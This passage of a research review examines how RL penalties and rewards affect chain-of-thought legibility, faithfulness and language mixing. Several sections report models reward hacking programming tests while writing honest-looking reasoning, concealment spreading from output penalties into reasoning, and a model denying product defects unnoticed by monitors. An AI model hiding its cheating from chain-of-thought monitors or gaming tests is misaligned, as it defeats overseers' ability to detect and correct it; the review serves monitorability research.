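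One commenter expects longer training to change the result. If strange tokens are already in the text, a model that sometimes uses them should earn at least as much reward as one that never does. The SPAR runs were too short to rule this out.

### Token budgets

The researchers also hoped that tight length limits would produce compressed reasoning that was hard to read but useful. They told the 7-billion-parameter model how many tokens to use and lowered its reward as the length of its response got further from that number.

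| Budget | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens on some problems, 500 on others | About 270 tokens on the 10-token problems, with 86.5% accuracy against 88.8% on the others |
| 50 tokens throughout | Little useful reasoning, with responses padded or trimmed to 50 tokens |
| Gradually reduced during training | About 180 tokens, with accuracy down from a peak of 80% to 47% |

With the 50-token budget, the model answered one question about a race by writing "The result is 14 meters" twice in five short lines. The answer was wrong, and the text was readable but contained no calculation. This was partly because the reward penalised even small departures from the budget, and on long runs the model gave up accuracy to match the length more exactly. The gradual version allowed some leeway around the target, and its reasoning generally stayed legible but could do much less.

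Setting the target length too long may make reasoning less legible. Another commenter trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, found that its reasoning kept getting shorter, and began penalising responses outside a target range. A target of about 600 tokens, with a wide margin, gave normal text, about 1,000 gave strange text, and about 1,600 gave complete nonsense. Higher temperatures made the text worse. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model with nothing useful to add may pad its response with gibberish.

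### How probable the base model finds RL-trained reasoning

A likelihood penalty can only help if RL makes the reasoning less probable under the pre-RL model. On familiar mathematics, RL seems to do the opposite. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model with GRPO for 500 steps, without a KL penalty. They sampled responses at successive checkpoints and found that the responses' perplexity under the base model fell during training, meaning the base model assigned them increasingly high probability. The trained policy also gave lower probability to the varied responses that the base model had originally written.

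They attribute this to RL training the model on its own samples. Suppose a model gives one correct solution to a question 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. The first gets about six times as much reinforcement, so its lead grows. Solutions that the model never samples get no reinforcement.

The narrowing also showed up in accuracy. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the larger Qwen model's average accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Before training, the Qwen models worked in both code and ordinary prose, and training almost eliminated the code. Both can be legible, so this change reduced variety without making the output harder to read.

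Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that RL left base-model perplexity largely unchanged. They generated chains of thought from both the base and trained models by always taking the most probable token. This method already excludes the improbable tokens that RL makes rarer, which may explain why they did not see the fall that Nguyen and colleagues saw in sampled text.

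Cai and colleagues also fed the trained models' text to the base model and marked every token that the base model did not rank as most likely. RL produced far fewer such tokens than supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output. Among the marked tokens from RL, words such as "Alright" and "Let" stood out at the start of the text, as did words such as "But" and "Wait" where the reasoning changed direction.

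These words are easy to read, and some seem to help. In a related test, Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens of an improved model's reasoning and let it continue. Its accuracy came close to the fully trained model's. A likelihood penalty based on the sum or mean would slightly discourage such openings. A floor usually wouldn't penalize them, since a token can be quite probable without being the most probable one.

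Fine-tuning and distillation both raised perplexity markedly, which strengthens the case for scoring with the fine-tuned or distilled checkpoint when RL starts from one.

### What a penalty can act on

A likelihood penalty therefore has little to correct on problems that a model can already partly solve. RLVR already moves the text towards what is most probable under the base model, and the penalty would push it further in that direction. A KL penalty can pull in the opposite direction. In the coin example from the previous section, a policy that learns to produce only heads gets a better likelihood score, but its KL divergence from the original coin rises from 0 to 0.51 per toss because it never produces tails.

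There may be more drift to correct on unfamiliar tasks, where Sullivan and Koller found some in small models. The perplexity studies used mathematics problems and models that already had a good deal of relevant training. Average perplexity can also fall while a few strange tokens remain. Neither study scored the long garbled passages that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ produce, so it is unclear whether a pre-RL model would assign them low probability.

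The experiments also differ in whether they tested legibility or only distance from the original text:

| Study | Measure of distance | Test of legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Likelihood under a language model | Indirect, by overlap with human translations |
| Lazaridou and colleagues | Likelihood under a language model | Direct, by whether people chose the right picture |
| *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* | KL divergence, as a training term | A language-model judge for the temperature runs, and sample responses for the KL runs |
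| Nguyen and colleagues | Perplexity under the base model | None |
| Cai and colleagues | Perplexity and the base model's first choices | None |

Only the picture game compared how well people understood text trained with and without a KL penalty, and its messages were single captions.

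## When the likelihood penalty hides reasoning instead of keeping it readable

A likelihood penalty favours text that the pre-RL model would probably have written. On a programming problem, that is usually a sincere attempt at a solution, and a plan to cheat the tests is much less likely. If the policy learns to cheat during reinforcement learning, its reward is slightly lower whenever it writes the plan down. It can avoid the lower reward by writing an honest-looking solution in its chain of thought and then submitting code that cheats. The chain of thought then stays readable but no longer reveals the cheating.

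The strength of this effect depends on whether the policy needs to plan in writing. Suppose a problem is so hard that the policy can pass the tests only by cheating, and that before training, 99% of its chains of thought set out an honest approach and 1% openly plan to cheat. The last two columns of the table show the share of honest-looking chains of thought under the best possible policy, calculated with the formulas from the section on scoring.

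| Value of a written plan | Pass rate after honest-looking text | Pass rate after an open plan | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Likelihood penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Large | 20% | 90% | 8% | 0% |

If writing out a plan to cheat doesn't help the model cheat, text that states the plan and honest-looking text earn the same task reward. The penalty is then the only difference between them, and nearly all the cheating goes unmentioned. If stating the plan makes cheating much more successful, the task reward outweighs the penalty. But once either weight rises above about 0.15, most of the text is honest-looking in both rows.

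### A KL penalty on models that learn to cheat

The experimental evidence comes from the KL penalty, which contains a likelihood penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found the problem in March 2026 while using open models to repeat an Anthropic study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. The models worked on hard programming problems in an environment with three known weaknesses, one of which a program could exploit by quitting before the tests ran. The system prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to use them. The models earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting their reasoning between the right tags.

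The models learned to exploit the tests anyway. Two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which differed only in the KL penalty, hacked at similar rates. But with the penalty, the model more often worked on a genuine algorithm in its chain of thought and then submitted an exploit. It did this even though the system prompt included a strong instruction that the reasoning must match the output. Golechha and colleagues did not draw a firm conclusion from two runs.

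UK AISI followed this up in June with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, using three random seeds with the penalty and three without. The model could solve fewer than 2% of the problems honestly. A language model compared each chain of thought with the code that followed and counted the reasoning as unfaithful if it left out a hack or described one that the code did not contain. Reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty, even at a weight of 0.02.

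In a single run of Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and close to 100% with it. UK AISI suspects the rate was already high without the penalty because Qwen's developers had fine-tuned it on correct reasoning about similar problems. If so, the model already tended to write honest-looking text, and the penalty strengthened that tendency.

The penalty did not reliably stop the cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on four models, and all four learned to exploit the tests at most of these weights. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar result for a Llama model that learned to exploit the language model grading its answers. The exploitation, as scored by a stronger judge, was much the same at every KL weight from 0 to 0.1.

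### Why the reasoning stopped mentioning the exploit

UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the model could describe the exploit, but the KL term suppresses the description. The term makes those words less probable, and the reward doesn't offset this because the exploit works without them. In support of this, the reasoning stayed much closer to the reference model's when it was unfaithful than when it was faithful.

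Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the same three exploits worked on every problem and a model could learn one and stop reasoning about it. UK AISI considers this unlikely to be the main cause, because the Olmo models trained without a penalty had the same exploits available and described them.

In one set of the March experiments, the team trained the models on synthetic documents about the exploits, then also described the exploits in the prompt. The larger Olmo model hacked without mentioning it, even though the KL weight for this training pipeline was zero. The team detected mentions with a keyword search, which can miss unusual descriptions, but the result suggests that silent hacking can also occur without a KL penalty.

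UK AISI also tried training for faithfulness directly, by subtracting 0.5 points whenever the reasoning did not match the code. A successful hack still earned 4 points. Nearly all the reasoning became faithful. But the same language model decided when to apply the penalty and measured the result, so the policy may partly have learned what that model accepts. UK AISI has a similar concern, and is unsure whether training for faithfulness would damage monitoring in other ways.

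In separate tests of misaligned behaviour, the models that hacked openly had about three times the misalignment rate of those that hacked silently. UK AISI suggests that a model may absorb cheating more deeply if it reasons about it, whereas a model that has memorised a trick does not generalise from it. If so, developers who train on exploitable tasks must choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that is less misaligned.

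The size of this difference is uncertain. In the March experiments, the larger Olmo model without a penalty had an average misalignment rate of only 6.4%, mostly from two tests in which a model could disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues also point out that misalignment may be harder to detect in models that do not reason openly about their goals. The silent hackers may therefore be less aligned than they appear.

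### Whether this happens in production training

Two of the conditions for silent hacking are plausible in commercial training. Anthropic's production environments had contained the same three exploits. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on tasks with known exploits and found that the models could almost always come up with the exploits without written reasoning. The third condition is pressure on the text, and outsiders do not know whether developers of closed models use a KL penalty.

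UK AISI gives several reasons why the result might not hold for frontier models. These models may already reason more faithfully, or their developers may train them to. The exploits were also very easy, with three tricks covering every problem. If a developer filtered out tasks with simple exploits, most of the remaining exploits would require some reasoning. UK AISI expects the reward for success to keep that reasoning in the chain of thought even under a KL penalty, as in the second row of the table above. It has not yet tested this with larger models or more realistic tasks.

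It nevertheless concludes that a KL penalty counts as training the chain of thought. A company that says it does not train on the chain of thought should therefore disclose any such penalty. The same would apply to a likelihood penalty, which acts on the text more directly.

### Penalising only the output

A simple remedy is to exempt the reasoning from the penalty. When UK AISI applied the KL term only to the code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half, to about 50%. The remaining unfaithfulness is surprising, because Olmo's reasoning was faithful without any KL penalty. Penalising the code alone was apparently enough to make some of the reasoning unfaithful.

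*[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* offers a possible explanation. The researchers, in the MATS training programme, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model logic puzzles about which objects set off a detector. They penalised the word "detector" in the final answer but not in the chain of thought. In some runs the word also disappeared from the chain of thought, an effect they call feedback spillover.

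A second puzzle was impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to cheat by reading or altering the program that checked its answer. Another language model penalised any admission of this in the output. The chain of thought also began to mention the cheating less, although the model kept doing it. The pass rate was 82.6% with the penalty and 93.8% without. In a run four times as long, it recovered to 87%, while the chain of thought mentioned the cheating even less often.

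Spillover could happen in two ways. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one may carry over to the other. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that avoids a topic makes an output that avoids it more likely, and training reinforces both. The second route could explain UK AISI's result, although UK AISI did not test this. Honest-looking reasoning probably makes ordinary-looking code more likely, which would reduce a KL penalty on the code.

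To block the first route, the researchers used one model for the reasoning and another for the output. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs. For the second route, they propose training the reasoning only on the task reward, and the output on both the task reward and the penalty. A developer could treat an output-only KL penalty the same way.

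These were toy experiments. Commenters on the note expect less spillover in larger models, which distinguish more sharply between thinking and answering. One also points out that the exploit needed little reasoning and that the penalty was designed to cause concealment. The model left out something it did not need to write, as the Olmo models did, rather than inventing a code in which to reason secretly.

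### Silent hacking without any penalty on wording

Removing every penalty on wording does not guarantee open reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward depended only on the output and contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward only for exceeding it. In another, the model had to write code that passed some tests and failed others.

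By the end of training, the models went against the stated intent in 87% of their answers on average, and a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. On the word-limit task, a model could write three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about staying within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt. This may be why Olmo behaved differently without a KL penalty, since UK AISI's prompt described the exploits, which gave the model a reason to discuss them. Yan and Hewitt used the same idea to make the reasoning more informative, first having a language model infer from a training run what the reward actually favoured. In a second run, they put this description into half of the prompts, and then trained the model to produce the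 resulting reasoning without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, especially on a task where the model judged other models' answers.

A likelihood penalty would not help here. The pre-RL model would assign a high likelihood to a discussion of the word limit, so the misleading reasoning would score well and an accurate account of the reward would probably score worse.

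### When a penalty on wording is harmless

UK AISI interprets its results with a framework that Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2026. The framework splits the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text of the chain of thought. The question is then whether text that scores well can also describe the computation needed for a good output.

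| Relation between the two rewards | Meaning | Example of a reward on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | High-scoring text leads the model towards computations that improve the output | A reward for sound reasoning steps |
| Orthogonal | Some high-scoring text accurately describes the computation | A reward for writing in capital letters |
| In conflict | High-scoring text cannot describe the computation | A penalty for mentioning a hack that the output reward favours |

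Kaufmann and colleagues predict that a reward on the chain of thought makes the reasoning harder to monitor only when it conflicts with the reward on the output. They tested this on two tasks, classifying each reward before training. In the first, the model kept track of a series of coin flips. A length penalty conflicted with the output reward in this task because it pushed the model towards abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with certainty. In the second, the model inserted a hidden weakness into code while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In both tasks, monitorability dropped sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to satisfy, which suggests that the models have a strong tendency to reason openly.

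The classification depends on the task as well as the reward. *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that when models were trained on mathematics with a length penalty, their reasoning became more faithful on a separate test with planted hints. The gain was larger when the reasoning shrank more, and it remained when the researchers compared responses of equal length. They do not yet understand why. One possible reason for the contrast is that a mathematical solution often contains repetition that a model can cut, whereas a model tracking coin flips may need every step.

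A likelihood penalty can fall into any of these categories. The table applies the framework to four situations. The effects are predictions, except in the second row.

| Situation | How the accurate description scores | Expected effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mathematics with garbled filler | Well | Removes the filler and leaves the steps |
| A hack that needs no written plan | Worse than an honest-looking solution | Removes mention of the hack |
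| A hack that needs a written plan | Worse than an honest-looking solution | Little at a low weight, concealment or fewer hacks at a high one |
| A useful method that the pre-RL model rarely uses | Worse than a familiar method | Makes the policy slower to adopt the method |

Only the first situation is clearly orthogonal. In the others, the conflict is a matter of degree, because the penalty takes some reward away from an accurate description but does not rule it out. A likelihood penalty is therefore safest when the task has reliable tests, the correct method can be explained in familiar language, and the policy needs to write that method out.

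A developer could look for conflict before training by writing short, accurate descriptions of known exploits and scoring them under the pre-RL model alongside honest solutions to the same problems. A large gap between the scores would be a warning. This would not reveal exploits the developer had not thought of, so comparing runs with and without the penalty would still be worthwhile.

The penalty's effect also depends on how the score combines log-probabilities. Suppose an admission of cheating has ten tokens at −0.5 and two at −6, which are less likely under the frozen model. Its log-probabilities sum to −17, compared with −6 for twelve tokens at −0.5, so a penalty on the sum discourages the admission. A floor that penalizes only tokens below −8 would affect neither text but would still penalize gibberish tokens at −12. Since talk of cheating is usually in plain English, a floor could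 in principle remove garbled text without removing confessions, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Fixing what the reasoning means

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take nearly the opposite approach to a likelihood penalty. They leave the model free to change its reasoning, but limit changes to the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. The difference is easiest to see by splitting the KL divergence in two:

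KL(reasoning and output) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(output, given the reasoning)

A full KL penalty applies to both terms. A likelihood penalty on the chain of thought acts only on the first. Anwar and colleagues drop the first term and replace the second with a related measure, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

The χ² divergence rises sharply when a rare output becomes common. Suppose that after a certain honest-looking chain of thought, the starting model writes a hack 1% of the time and honest code 99%. If training raises the share of hacks to 50%, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and the χ² divergence is about 24. The limits in the experiments were between 0.2 and 1, so a change like this would incur a very large penalty.

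UK AISI's output-only KL penalty also acted on the second term alone, and half of the reasoning was still unfaithful. Anwar and colleagues therefore add the reward from their earlier paper, which measures how much information the reasoning and the output share. The quarter of the chains of thought that score highest on this measure all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. The information reward updates only the reasoning tokens, and the χ² limit updates only the output tokens. The method uses no monitor, so the policy does not learn what a particular monitor detects.

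The reward would be unsafe without the limit. If a model always hacked after honest-looking reasoning and wrote honest code after reasoning about hacking, its reasoning would predict its behaviour perfectly but mislead readers every time. The limit discourages such reversals because the text has its usual meanings in the starting model's reasoning.

### Recovering reasoning lost to compression

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first made a model's reasoning worse. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps on science questions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing long responses. The length penalty applied only when all eight of the model's answers to a question were correct. On GPQA-Diamond, the median chain of thought shrank from 881 to 261 tokens.

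A language model graded legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, following Emmons and colleagues. The monitorability score, which is the geometric mean of the two grades, fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Coverage accounted for most of the drop, falling from 3.670 to 3.235. The compressed reasoning was still mostly readable but omitted steps, which a likelihood penalty does not restore.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model with the information reward and a χ² limit of 1:

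| Test set | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The training used only GPQA questions, but the gains carried over to MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and to AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy also rose on all three sets. The average for the worst of four chains of thought per question improved too, with 60.8% of the loss recovered on GPQA-Diamond.

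Some of this recovery comes from writing more, as the median chain of thought on GPQA-Diamond grew from 261 tokens to 384. A fair comparison is with the model after 100 steps of compression, which used 367 tokens and scored 3.617. Stopping there would have avoided about 44% of the loss while keeping 83% of the token savings, so the method's advantage on GPQA-Diamond is modest. On AIME, the model after 100 steps did better than the repaired one, scoring 3.734 with 1,583 tokens against 3.685 with 1,637. The method is therefore most useful when a developer already has a compressed model and can't go back to an earlier version.

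### Reversing learned concealment in code

Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to conceal cheating. They had trained it to pass the visible tests on programming problems while avoiding detection by a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify the hacks.

| Model | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
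| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit in place, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks, but there were far fewer hacks, so undetected ones fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. With the reward alone, only about 5% of answers were undetected hacks, but more than two-thirds were ordinary failures and the monitor raised many more false alarms. The results also depended on the exact limit. False alarms rose to 15% when the limit was 0.5 instead of 0.4, and to 12% when it was 1.

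Most of the improvement came from changes in what the model did. Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving the repaired model's reasoning to the original model and having it write the code. The original model produced correct solutions 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% using its own reasoning and 48.2% for the repaired model. The repaired model's reasoning had kept its meaning, and the model had learned to think about solving the problem.

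This differs from UK AISI's reward for faithfulness, which made the model's reasoning honest but didn't stop the hacking. A model can switch to an honest solution only if it can find one. UK AISI chose problems that its model could rarely solve, so Anwar and colleagues' method might have led the model to hack openly there instead.

A third experiment used a customer-service version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to deny known product defects without mentioning this in its reasoning. After the repair, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. The denial rate varied widely between runs and had been lower earlier in training, so the improvement in detection is more dependable than the drop in denials.

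### What shared information leaves out

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object to the information reward because reasoning can be informative about an output without revealing what an overseer wants to know. For example, a chain of thought that lists a program's variable names makes the program's text much more predictable, but doesn't reveal whether the program cheats. Fu and colleagues instead train models to describe how a hint or a pressure in the prompt affected them. This targets the relevant information, but the developer has to decide in advance which influences to include.

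The information reward also encourages length. On a set of ethical questions, a smaller GPT-OSS model's reasoning grew from about 33 sentences to 61 after 50 training steps and 109 after 100. Anwar and colleagues chose the 50-step version after seeing how verbose the 100-step version was.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) strengthen the link between reasoning and answer without adding a reward. One of their methods prevents the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during weight updates, so training can improve the answer only through the chain of thought. Another leaves the model's calculation unchanged and blocks only the learning signal along the direct path between prompt and answer. On code-repair tasks with exploitable tests, their methods made reward hacking more visible in the reasoning. Since the reward is unchanged, a model has the same incentive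 to hack.

None of these methods scores the wording directly. The χ² limit indirectly offers some protection against a private code, because the starting model must be able to produce similar outputs from the same text. But a person may still be unable to follow the text, and fluent text can also carry hidden content, which is one reason researchers test reasoning by paraphrasing it.

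## Rewards for staying in one language

A language-consistency reward increases the policy's reward when its chain of thought stays in a chosen language. It needs only a program that can tell languages apart, not a second language model. Unlike the likelihood penalty, it has already been used in practice. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, and other groups have since tested their own versions.

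### How DeepSeek's reward works

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as a simple share:

language reward = target-language words in the CoT / all words in the CoT

Suppose the target is English and the policy writes "So these are 相似 triangles with equal angles", where the Chinese word means "similar". Seven of the eight words are English, so the sentence scores 7/8, or 0.875. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a program might count each character separately and get 7/9, or about 0.78.

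The developers added this share directly to the rest of the reward. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, a correct answer after the sentence above earns 1.875 in total. A correct answer after reasoning entirely in Chinese earns 1, the same as a wrong answer after reasoning entirely in English.

Much smaller differences also matter, because GRPO's normalisation magnifies them as it does with a likelihood score. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, three of them use only English, and the fourth contains one Chinese word in a hundred. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.99, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. This magnification is useful here because it helps remove the last few stray words. Once all four answers are entirely in English, their rewards are equal and no longer change the model.

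A model can raise the share of its words that are in the target language by adding filler, just as it can raise a mean log-probability. If 10 words in 100 are Chinese and the rest are English, the reward for staying in English is 0.90. Adding 100 English words of filler would raise it to 0.95.

### What the reward cost

The developers tested the reward by training a smaller model with and without it. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the 2025 Nature version of the paper, they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, and trained it for about 5,000 steps in each run. Language consistency remained stable with the reward and gradually fell without it, although the scale of the published chart suggests that it still stayed above roughly 86%. The two runs performed comparably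 on competition mathematics, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on coding.

DeepSeek's comparison used the small distilled model, and performance fell only in coding, but later papers often describe the result more broadly. For example, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) says that discouraging mixing in DeepSeek-R1 "was found to degrade accuracy". The main text of the DeepSeek paper may have contributed to this, since it mentions a slight loss of performance without saying where.

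Even the coding result is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason. The supplement describes one run of each kind, so a slight difference could be due to chance. An extra reward can also slow learning by competing with the reward for correct answers.

### Where the mixing comes from

To find out which stage of training causes language mixing, Li and colleagues gave related models 500 math problems in Chinese and in English. They counted switches only in ordinary text, not in formulas. The table gives their results for the Chinese questions.

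| Model | Latest stage of training | Answers with a switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

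The RLVR models generally mixed languages the most, and the models trained on human feedback mixed them the least. On English questions, none of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of answers. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the critical stage, but they call this preliminary because the models also differ in other parts of their training. The base Qwen model mixed languages before any RL, so RLVR seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

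DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in more of its answers than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though only R1 had the language reward. Li and colleagues suspect this is because they always took the most probable token instead of sampling. The last column suggests another possible reason, which is that a reward for the share of target-language words barely penalises a one-word switch. R1 switched about 4.4 times per question on average, against 0.2 for R1-Zero, yet less than half as much of its text was in the wrong language.

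They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through a GRPO run, using English questions. The share of answers mixing languages rose from 25% before training to 100% after 1,800 steps. For most of that time, mixed answers scored higher than the others (0.681 to 0.441 at step 800, for example), so GRPO would have reinforced the mixing along with whatever made those answers better. At step 1,200, however, mixed answers scored lower, 0.555 to 0.611. The samples were probably small, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/64. The correlation also doesn't establish whether switching languages caused the higher scores.

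### Useful switches and habits

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by preventing the switches. They allowed QwQ-32B-Preview to produce only Chinese and language-neutral tokens while it answered the Chinese version of the mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85%.

The same restriction helped on another test, Gaokao Cloze, which has 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The model did better when it had to stay in Chinese than when it could choose its language. Li and colleagues suggest that it had seen many such questions in Chinese during pre-training but still tended to switch to English.

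Blocking tokens may itself also hurt performance. A model about to write an English term has to find a substitute mid-sentence, which it never had to do in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. The 5.6-point drop therefore probably overstates what the model would lose if it had learned to reason in Chinese.

The researchers compared complete answers with and without a language switch at a given position. The model made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced others at points where both languages were likely. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was right at 76% of the 2,670 labelled positions in Gaokao Cloze, helped at 14% and did harm at 10%. It also made no difference at most of the labelled positions in the other test.

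Their examples suggest why. In one Chinese answer, the model used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. This word is more precise than either of the usual Chinese translations and takes one token instead of two, which could help. In other answers, the model wrote "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English and otherwise continued in Chinese, probably because its training data contained those phrases. Sometimes it switched languages completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

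Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help, and used it to block harmful switches and force helpful ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on the general mathematics problems and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze, though the gains varied considerably between test splits. This suggests that some switching is useful, but a model that has learned when to switch gains only a little from it. Li and colleagues describe mixing as a deliberate strategy, which is hard to reconcile with so many neutral switches.

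### When the reader's language is not English or Chinese

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied mixing across 15 languages and found that it was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, the languages these models know best. Models usually returned to the language of the question for the final answer. The researchers measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language, and found that it increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average entropy rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics.

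A test of the effect on accuracy used a smaller set of six languages and three distilled models. The models solved logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, while a filter limited their reasoning to certain scripts. For English, French and Chinese questions, reasoning in the question's own script was about as accurate as reasoning with no script restriction. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the question's own script gave the lowest accuracy. Forcing the models to use Latin script on Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms.

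The experiment does not show that a model can reason in French without performing worse. French and English share the Latin script, so a model that answered a French question by reasoning in English would have passed the filter.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, controlled the language of the model's reasoning by beginning it with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the requested language. The next table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged over 11 languages. "Before" means the prompt only asked for the language.

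| Test | Requested language used, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

On the two hard tests, the opening sentence more than doubled the use of the requested language but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. On school mathematics, where the model already used the requested language nearly every time, accuracy rose slightly. Skywork-OR1-32B, another reasoning model, lost about 15 points on AIME.

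Qi and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but they measured how much accuracy a model lost when made to reason in languages it had rarely used for hard problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, it used the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell. More RL in those languages might reduce the loss further.

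### Training models to stay in the reader's language

Without any reward for language, outcome-based RL can make the mismatch worse. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions in ten languages. When free to choose, the original model answered Thai questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41% of the time. After three passes through the training data, it answered 99.7% of them in English. The KL penalty in the training objective did not prevent this at the weight they used.

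The polyGRPO method varies the language during training. For each question, the policy writes one answer with no restriction on language and four in randomly chosen languages, and the reward depends only on correctness and format. On MGSM, the trained model averaged 75.9% across languages, compared with 73.0% for a version that always reasoned in English during training. Reasoning in several languages seems to have helped the model learn, even though it ended up reasoning in English.

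Wu and colleagues then restored the language of the question by starting each response with a short word or phrase, such as "D'accord" for French. The model reasoned in that language every time, except in Swahili, and still beat the English-trained version. Wu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. However, MGSM contains only school mathematics, and Qi and colleagues also found little or no loss on that test with their largest distilled model.

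Two other groups made language part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues used the strict check described earlier to train M-Thinker, a pair of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), in which only correct answers could earn a language bonus. The table compares these rewards with DeepSeek's. It omits format rewards and counts a correct answer as 1.

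| Answer and reasoning | DeepSeek's share | M-Thinker's strict check | Bonus for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, target language | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct, another language | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, target language | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, another language | 0 | −1 | 0 |

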